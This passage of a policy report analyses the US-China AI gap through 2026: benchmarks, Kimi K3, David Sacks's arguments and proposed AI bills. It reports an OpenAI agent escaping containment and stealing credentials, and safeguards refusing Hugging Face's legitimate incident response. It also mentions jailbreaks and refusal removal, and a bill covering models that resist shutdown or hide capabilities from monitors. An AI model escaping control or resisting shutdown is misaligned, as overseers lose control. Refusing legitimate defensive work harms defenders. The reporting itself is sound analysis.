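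Part of the difference from CAISI's eight months comes from how each organisation counts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind if the lag is the age of the American model it had matched, GPT-5. Epoch AI instead measures how long the best American model has been ahead of Kimi K2.6's score. It therefore counts from just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, which gives a lag of five months.

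The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. AISI took this range from outside data, so it may not be a separate measurement. In its own hacking tests, AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put V4 about five months behind on short hacking tasks.

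Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, by contrast, describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". It relies on votes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026, with 1,503 points to 1,464.

That percentage is misleading because the zero on this kind of rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. The usual formula for such ratings gives a more useful figure. With a 39-point lead, voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. So Arena's visitors did rate the two models as close, though mostly on everyday questions.

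Stanford HAI also describes doubts about Arena. Researchers have found that developers can test several versions of a model on the site, and that training on Arena data improves a model's ranking. A high ranking may therefore partly reflect how well a developer has adapted to the site's voters.

### Effort, unreleased models and the tester's interest

A model can do better on a test when it has a better setup. Brand and Lambert objected that CAISI gave models only a few basic tools and a fixed budget of tokens. Programmers normally use products such as Claude Code, which guide the model through a long job, and developers train their models to work in them. Brand thinks a better test would show open models closer to the frontier than CAISI found, while Lambert thinks it would show closed models further ahead.

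The simple setup may have hurt V4 more than Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI's score for V4 was almost seven points below the one DeepSeek reported, while its score for Opus 4.6 was only about two points below the figure in DeepSeek's table. The true lag could therefore be somewhat shorter than eight months, but this is too little evidence to correct the estimate.

CAISI took some care to get the best out of the model. It ran the weights on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check its setup. Running the model itself also avoided a problem with some other private tests, which rely on outside hosting companies that may run open models badly.

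Another objection is that CAISI's estimate covers only publicly released models. It therefore leaves out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which CAISI later found better than GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks. Including it would probably have widened the gap in hacking. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and no outsider has measured those. Release dates partly reflect developers' decisions about timing, so they are an imperfect guide to who could build what first.

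CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and said it was dangerous to rely on foreign AI. His comparison is a fair summary of the hacking scores but not of the general knowledge scores, where DeepSeek's V3.1 was less than a point behind GPT-5. Outsiders cannot check the PortBench result because CAISI has not published the benchmark.

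Companies and officials who cite Chinese models against safety rules have a stronger case when the American lead looks small, but Lutnick had an interest in showing a large one. CAISI also published findings that did not help his case, including V4's lower costs and Kimi K2 Thinking's higher score than GPT-5 in one mathematics contest. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead is only slightly above the seven-month average that Epoch AI calculated separately.

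### Which 2025 claims held

Adam Thierer's "China Has Caught Up", from April 2025, was nearly true only by Arena's measure, on which Stanford HAI put R1 just five points behind the best American model in February 2025. OpenAI released o3 eight days after Thierer testified, and Epoch AI still ranked no Chinese model above it at the end of the year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 narrowly passed o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

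*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, quoted an unnamed American AI executive who said the U.S. lead was "closer to three months" than to the 18 months others claimed. Both figures fall outside Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months. Jack Clark's estimate that R1 was about six months behind has held up well.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in March 2025 that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He was right about the year before, but the evidence since then has been mixed. The gap grew over time on CAISI's chart and shrank in AISI's hacking tests, while Brand and Lambert read Epoch AI's index as showing a fairly steady gap of three to seven months since R1. It would be a mistake to repeat Lehane's statement as a description of a continuing trend.

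In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suggested a reason the lag might persist that does not involve safety rules. He wrote that the richest American developers pay enormous sums for new training tasks, and that Chinese developers often buy them later at a steep discount. If so, Chinese developers can follow for less money, but always with a delay. Lambert expects open models to struggle more as the frontier moves into fields such as law and accounting, where good training data is harder to get.

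Marc Bhargava told the House in May 2025 that many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent of the way there". Any such figure depends on the test. That August, V3.1 achieved 99 percent of GPT-5's score on general knowledge and 54 percent of GPT-5's score on Cybench.

Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 in one mathematics contest and was about level on one test of general knowledge, but it trailed on CAISI's other six tests. If Huang's figure of speech, "nanoseconds", meant that the two countries were practically level, these results are mostly evidence against it. The claim that Chinese models were cheaper was true of R1 compared with o1 in January 2025, false of V3.1 compared with GPT-5 mini that September, and mostly true of V4 compared with GPT-5.4 mini in April 2026.

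## Kimi K3 and two opposite readings of it, July 2026

Eleven weeks after CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, another Chinese company announced Kimi K3, which seemed to have closed most of the gap. David Sacks opposed new AI rules and cited the model as a sign that America could lose the AI race. Six days later he still opposed new rules, but said the panic about the model had to stop.

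### First place in a coding ranking

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that works with text and images. The voting site Arena ran blind comparisons of front-end code, the code for the parts of a website or app that users see. Developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with Sol and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

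A second article, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". A few rankings were limited evidence for so broad a claim. K3 had just come out, and Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July, so outsiders could not yet run the model on their own machines. The article acknowledged that the successors OpenAI and Anthropic were building, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, might restore some of the lead.

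Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and below only Fable 5 and Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

Fedasiuk's estimate is reasonable by one way of counting. Fable 5 had come out in June, so the best American model had been ahead of K3's level for little more than a month. Counting from the release of the American models that K3 had overtaken gives up to three months, because GPT-5.5 came out in April. Both figures are far below eight months. But V4 had also looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, until CAISI added hacking and private programming tasks.

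### "How you lose the AI race"

Sacks responded on 17 July. He had stepped down as the White House's "AI czar" in March, but he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and still had influence with Trump. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his post on X, which called K3's results "concerning" and noted that a Chinese model had never topped the front-end ranking before. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that "this is how you lose the AI race."

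Anthropic had pushed for approval five weeks earlier, when it proposed a law that would let the government block the release of frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Sacks instead wanted "permissionless innovation", with the government handling risks "in a targeted way". He also told Axios that some companies were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors.

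But the approval rules he objected to did not yet exist, so they could not explain how Moonshot had caught up. Moriarty reported that the executive order Trump signed on 2 June only set up a voluntary framework for sharing advanced models with the government before release. Bans on data centres could eventually hurt developers by limiting their computing power, but they are not safety rules, because they restrict buildings rather than models.

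Other people saw K3 as evidence for their own concerns. Constantin reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, compared China's spending with the roughly $1 trillion American companies were putting into AI, and called for a congressional investigation. K3's scores are compatible with all three explanations.

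Sacks's post is more convincing as a forecast. If K3 was only weeks behind in coding, a two-month approval process could leave a Chinese model as the best one available to programmers. American companies would then lose customers even if their research did not slow.

The government had recently shown how this could happen. In mid-June it used export controls to block Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, after receiving reports of a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of Sol until the company could give assurances about the model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after about two weeks. If the controls had lasted another two and a half weeks, Sol would have been the only publicly available model ahead of K3 on Artificial Analysis's ranking.

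These controls count as a safety rule, even though they came from an export law. Sacks's position on them was consistent with his warning in late June, reported in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), that restricting access to the best American models risked undercutting Trump's strategy.

### The security work that American models refused

Over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, Sacks turned to the safeguards companies build into their models. *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI* (Nusca, 2026) quotes his post: "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness." He accused Anthropic of making the country less competitive. He also criticised an analysis of K3 by Dean Ball, who had questioned OpenAI's preemption proposal the year before and now worked there. When Ball disputed the criticism, Emil Michael, an under secretary of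 defense, called him a "supreme idiot".

Sacks also had a better argument than the insults, based on an incident at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, where an AI agent had broken into some internal systems and stolen passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on the day Moonshot announced K3, reports that the company's security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker using frontier models hosted by outside companies. The hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

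The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own servers. The work took hours, when it would usually take days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that the refusals came from a leading American company's model and quoted Sacks, who wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on "tasks that Chinese models handle without issue".

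The incident supports his first statement, because the safeguards stopped people from doing legitimate and urgent work, and a weaker model without them was more useful. It does not support removing all the safeguards, because a model that analyses attack code for anyone will also do it for attackers. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers, which also keeps passwords and attack data inside the company. That is good advice even if hosted models never refuse a request, and the model does not have to be Chinese.

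Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders needed the same capabilities as attackers and that open models were the fastest way to provide them. His business depends on open models, but he was right that a security team cannot wait for a provider's permission during an attack. A provider could also verify security teams in advance and give them a less restricted version, which would help the teams that had signed up without giving everyone the same help.

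It is less clear whether American rules caused the refusals. Companies choose many of their own safeguards, but the government had recently pushed for stricter ones. After the June controls, Anthropic worked with officials to train a stronger classifier, a program that detects and blocks certain requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the model's safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. According to the company, the reported jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive security work. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, so the new classifier may not have been involved.

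In June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a security executive, had already urged the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. The group argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported. Sacks's argument about the safeguards is similar, but the safeguards blocked particular requests, while the June restrictions took the whole model away from defenders. Anyone who worries about refusals during an attack has at least as much reason to worry about a government order that makes the model unavailable.

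On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was its own agent, which had escaped containment during a security test. The incident therefore supported both the complaint that safeguards on American hosted models were too crude for defenders and the complaint that a leading American developer had failed to contain a dangerous model. Fewer safety rules would not help with the second problem.

### What the joint tests found

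On 23 July the British AI Security Institute and CAISI published their tests of K3's hacking skills. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks, and a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the second test. These are the results, mostly from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with the leading American models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's code execution result from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

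| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The most serious outcome that ExploitBench measures is full code execution, which means the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it for about half of the flaws and K3 for none. This gap is much larger than one would expect from the coding rankings, and it is direct evidence against the claim that China had drawn level in every field.

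The network result is less comforting, because K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It can therefore sometimes compromise a small, badly defended network if someone has already given it a way in. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulation was also easier than most real attacks, because nobody was defending the network and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

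The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore overstates how much more help an ordinary attacker could get from an American model than from K3, since the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on. It also doesn't measure how much those safeguards hinder defenders such as Hugging Face. That would require testing the same American model on legitimate security work with and without its safeguards.

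The results offer evidence both for and against the argument that safeguards are futile. K3 is a poor substitute when an American model refuses to help with the hardest attacks in ExploitBench, but it might be good enough for an attack on a weak network. Nobody could withdraw K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. The Decoder suggested that American safeguards may even have helped keep K3 weak at hacking, because a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would get few answers about advanced attacks. This explanation holds only if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleged.

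The tests did not cover K3's coding or cost. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models. The two bodies updated the assessment on 12 August, but it still covered only cyber skills. The next day Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also complained that the centre had no permanent leader.

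### The same conclusion from two readings

After the tests came out, Sacks wrote: "Secretary Howard Lutnick is right. The Kimi Panic needs to stop." Lutnick's department maintained that the United States still led. The next day Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, objected that Sacks was using the situation to promote his usual views on American primacy and minimal regulation. Marcus did not doubt the tests and agreed that China was closing the gap, but he denied that too much American regulation was the reason.

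Sacks had therefore described the American lead in three ways in less than seven weeks:

| Date | The state of the race | What Sacks concluded about rules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | America is "only six to nine months ahead" | An approval agency, an "FDA for AI", could lose America the race |
| 17 July | A Chinese model is "at or near the frontier" | Approving models before release is how to lose the race |
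| 23 July | The panic about K3 is unjustified | Regulation should still be minimal |

It is reasonable to revise an estimate of the lead when better tests appear, but strong and weak results cannot both add support for light rules. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that light rules are best, and that K3's test results are equally likely to be strong or weak. If strong results would raise that chance to 70 percent, weak results must lower it to 50 percent, because the two figures must average 60.

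The best defence of Sacks is that a narrow lead and a preserved lead can both support light rules, for different reasons. Even a short delay could lose a narrow lead. If the lead has survived, the present policy may be working, and Congress should hesitate to change it. K3 could also be excellent at web pages and poor at hacking, so the rankings of 17 July and the tests of 23 July are compatible, and a person could accept both and still want light rules.

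Those two reasons need different evidence, and each reading of K3 also creates a problem for Sacks. If K3 had caught up by 17 July, it did so about eighteen months after Trump rescinded the federal duty to report safety tests. American frontier developers had worked under roughly the light rules that Sacks recommended, apart from California's SB 53, in force since January, and the two weeks of export controls in June. He could reply that the United States would have lost its lead sooner under heavier rules, but then he would need an estimate of how much such rules slow developers down.

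If America was still comfortably ahead on 23 July, it had more time for testing. Light rules may also not be the reason it stayed ahead, since it had far more computing power and investment.

Sacks's conclusion would be weakened if a rule took effect and the lead shrank no faster than before, or if a developer went through mandatory tests and still released its models on schedule. A lead that kept shrinking under light rules would at least count against the claim that such rules are enough to preserve it. In the remarks the press quoted, Sacks named no result that would change his mind. His conclusion could still be right, but this suggests that his view of rules rested mainly on other beliefs, such as his confidence in permissionless innovation, and that K3 was an occasion to repeat it.

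Other people's views on rules were just as stable. On 27 July, four days after the tests, the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) used K3 to warn that Congress might stop American companies from catching up. According to Caixin Global's *Moonshot open sources Kimi K3 as US China AI tensions intensify* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded to the debate by repeating his earlier calls for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for frontier models.

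### The rules proposed in July

Sacks's warning about approving models before release fits some of that summer's proposals much better than others. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wanted developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Six House members from both parties proposed security audits by independent auditors whom the Commerce Department would accredit. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described both proposals and a third bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July.

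| Proposal | Main duty or power | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | The government could block models that fail independent safety tests | Yes |
| Warner, July | Developers submit models to the National Security Agency before release | Yes, by as long as the tests take |
| Six House members, July | Accredited auditors examine the security of the most powerful models | Possibly, depending on when the audit happens |
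| Lieu and Moran, July | Developers keep the ability to shut their models down, and report incidents | Hardly, if they already have that ability |

Warner's proposal comes closest to what Sacks fears. But the agency would presumably focus on national security dangers such as hacking, where the joint tests had found a large American lead. K3's first place for front-end code is weak evidence about whether testing for those dangers is worthwhile. It is more relevant to the commercial cost of testing, because a developer that waits for permission to release a model with strong hacking skills also has to wait to sell its coding skills.

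The Lieu and Moran bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would not require approval. The draft covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and applies to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. The companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

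Such incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding what it can do from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. After one, the department could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

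The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Moonshot announced K3, so the bill was not a response to the Chinese model. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Ted Lieu's office (2026) instead cited two American incidents: the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

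The bill may not fit either case well. Its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, so lawyers could argue over whether an agent's escape from a test counts. A report that users can get around a model's safeguards, as with Fable 5, might not count either. But the bill would give the government a clearer procedure than export law does, with milder options and a route to the courts. That could make a sudden shutdown less disruptive for developers.

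Complying with its main duty would also take the leading developers little effort. Anthropic had already shown in June that it could take its models offline. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had told Congress in 2025 that modest rules would help America compete, argued in the announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expected developers with reliable controls to win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible for hospitals or banks, but he offered no evidence that they would choose a model for its controls.

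K3 does expose a weakness in the bill. It does not exempt foreign companies, but a shutdown order to Moonshot could not disable copies of K3 that other people had downloaded. Some customers might prefer a model that no government can switch off, especially after losing access to Fable 5 in June. The shutdown power would then put American developers at a competitive disadvantage, even if the bill never delayed an American release.

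Some administration officials wanted to restrict the Chinese models instead, and K3 revived their push for measures that could amount to a ban, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Sacks opposed this too, accusing the leading American companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in the week of the tests, the White House defended open models while threatening sanctions against Chinese companies it accused of copying American models.

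### What K3 cost and who used it

K3 was cheaper than its American rivals, but by a smaller margin than R1 had been. It cost about $12 per million tokens, 40 percent less than Opus 4.8 and close to Anthropic's mid-range models. In January 2025, R1's output price had been 96 percent below that of OpenAI's o1. Per-token prices can also be misleading, as CAISI had found with DeepSeek V3.1.

Demand for K3 was still so strong that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days of the launch because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights later that month, which allowed other companies to run K3 on their own chips. A developer that is short of chips can spread its model this way, although it may earn less from each user.

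The popularity of Chinese models is not evidence that safety rules were driving customers to China. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that businesses had already been moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared. None of the July proposals was law. Price and the ability to modify a model explain much of the appeal. The June shutdown may have added to it, but nobody has measured how many customers left because of the shutdown.

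In August the American legal technology company Harvey introduced Tenet, a legal model it had built by training K3 further on legal data. Sacks praised it as an example of American companies "building world-class specialized models", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China* (2026). He argued that restricting open models would not stop China from building "the next Kimi". Five weeks earlier he had called K3's success concerning. Harvey's use of K3 is a good argument against banning Chinese open models, since a ban would have taken K3 away from an American business, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI or Anthropic should have to test their own models before release.

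## Chinese models as a reason for more rules, August–December 2026

David Sacks had cited Kimi K3 as a reason not to add new AI rules. By November, two senior House Republicans were citing Chinese models as a reason to add some, though most of these would apply to American companies and agencies that use the Chinese models. Over the same months, other members of Congress wrote bills to test American frontier models and, in some cases, block them. The sponsors of the strictest bill cited accidents with American systems rather than Chinese releases.

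K3 soon became an argument for restriction. Ryan Fedasiuk had judged in July that China was only weeks behind. In August, his *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) concluded that Washington should stop Chinese developers from freeriding on American work, which is a different remedy from lighter rules at home.

### What three companies told Congress

In April, three months before K3, two Republican House chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, opened a joint investigation. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* quotes them telling Anysphere that the issue was "not simply market competition" but the risk that American software would come to depend on models shaped by Beijing's aims. They added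 the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation in July and published a 50-page report on 20 November.

Most of their detailed evidence came from the companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

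DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each of which cost at least $5,000 to run. The total was at least $125,000, a trivial sum for a company of DoorDash's size, though it may have been much higher. The number of families is better evidence that DoorDash's engineers like Chinese models than that its business depends on them.

The chairmen called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and they had picked Airbnb and Anysphere because both reportedly used Chinese models already. For the wider economy they relied on downloads. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports their figure that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year, though a download may be a student's experiment. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter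 China models*, adds that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, so its customers probably care more about price than most businesses do. Spending would normally show how much businesses use Chinese models, but Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing.

Nobody knows what share of American AI use involves Chinese models. But large companies clearly use these models for real work, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence for most of the capability claims of 2025. Adam Thierer's "China Has Caught Up" relied on published scores, and better tests soon contradicted it. Airbnb, by contrast, was describing its own systems to a committee that disapproved of them, and had no reason to exaggerate.

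### Why they chose Chinese models

The chairmen attributed the adoption of Chinese models to their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and to the lack of an American open-weight model competitive at the same price. In the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. They had already conceded most of this in their July letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

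Safety rules are not among the reasons in that finding. This is further evidence against the claim that strict rules let foreign open-weight models take over the market, though a law that delayed American models or made them more expensive could still speed up a shift that began because of price.

It also makes the size of the American lead less relevant. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argued that the United States had bet on leading through frontier models, and that this strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If she is right, America could stay eight months ahead and still lose many customers. Repealing a testing duty for the most expensive models would do little to keep customers like Airbnb, which was not looking for the most capable model available.

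### Dependence and the Huawei comparison

The chairmen compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee had warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen argued that AI would be worse because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, which makes it harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower.

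Composer 2 is good evidence that Chinese models can be hard to trace, because a company that bought Cursor had no easy way to learn that the model came from Moonshot. The evidence that they are hard to remove is much weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. It would mostly have to test another model and adjust its software, while telecom carriers had to replace physical equipment across their networks.

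A Chinese company also cannot take back weights that Airbnb has already downloaded. Airbnb could lose access to later versions, and the chairmen cited some evidence that this might happen: new licences required some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An American company that lost access would keep the old model or pay more for an American one. That would be expensive for some, but so far the claim of dependence is a forecast supported by one company's estimate for one model.

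Some of the security evidence was also weak. The committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and noted that American companies used some of the same model families as the Chinese military. But a free model will have many kinds of users, and researchers had built Chinese military applications on Meta's Llama too. More relevantly, independent researchers reported that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which a business could miss in ordinary testing.

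### Five months behind in hacking

The chairmen's most serious claim was that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their evidence was the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. The US standards agency NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work to date.

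Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier, so by the chairmen's own dates the lag was five months, barely less than six. This fits a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute, cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills. The lag had hardly changed, but it mattered much more now that the frontier included models that could write working attacks.

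Zhipu's safeguards offered little protection. The chairmen reported that someone had spent about $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

This is stronger evidence for the futility argument than R1 or K3. K3 did not achieve full code execution in the British and American tests in July, so refusals by American models still kept that capability from most people. If the September finding is right, anyone with a few thousand dollars and enough computing power could now get something close to that capability. A rule that delays a similar American model would then protect nobody from attackers who already have Zhipu's. Such a rule could still be useful for the next, more dangerous model. The five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model also gave defenders time to fix flaws.

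The chairmen did not draw the conclusion that safety rules are futile. They wanted to limit where Americans use Chinese models.

### Rules for users and rules for developers

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The federal ban would have a narrow waiver process. They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A contractor would need such a list to discover the origin of a model like Composer 2.

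That autumn the administration was also considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October Zhou described the overall US approach as purchasing limits, technical defences and domestic competition rather than a blanket ban (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

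| Measure | Whom it would affect | Is it a safety rule for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on Chinese models in federal and critical work | Agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators | No, it limits what they may use |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | American companies that use them | No, it informs customers and investors |
| September open-source bill | Developers and users of open models | No, it promotes some models and warns about others |
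| Federal computing power and purchases for American open models | American open-weight developers | No, it is a subsidy |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Frontier developers | Yes |

People can consistently want the first four without the fifth, or the fifth alone. A government worried about a hidden flaw in Qwen has a good reason to keep it out of a power station, but this has no bearing on whether OpenAI should test its next model.

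The bar would also do little to prevent attacks, because criminals can use Chinese models regardless of American procurement rules. In their foreword, the chairmen described breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are a reason to help banks defend themselves, whichever models they use.

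Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies buying Chinese models would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. The same complaint would apply equally well to AI developers, Chinese or American.

### The laboratories ask for rules

In March 2025, OpenAI cited R1 in asking for relief from state laws, with only voluntary federal testing in return. In June 2026 it instead proposed that Congress first copy recent and pending state laws into federal law, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois, and only then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this plan as "reverse federalism". OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI, which would measure how far AI systems were improving themselves.

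The new plan includes the replacement rule that critics said was missing in 2025. The case for it also depends much less on China, since a single federal rule would end the patchwork of state laws regardless of the size of the American lead.

*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) reported that by mid-September executives at the leading companies were publicly saying their technology needed reining in, while President Trump called the fear of it a hoax. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023 but called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025. Brockman was an early backer of Leading the Future,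 the political network that campaigned against the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

China still features heavily in Anthropic's papers, but mostly as a reason for chip controls and action against distillation. In its May policy paper, Anthropic accepted one of Sacks's premises, that a shorter lead leaves less room for rules, but responded by trying to lengthen the lead. That approach depends on the controls working. If they fail and a Chinese company catches up, Anthropic will need another argument to persuade a government that is afraid of losing.

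### The charge of self-interest

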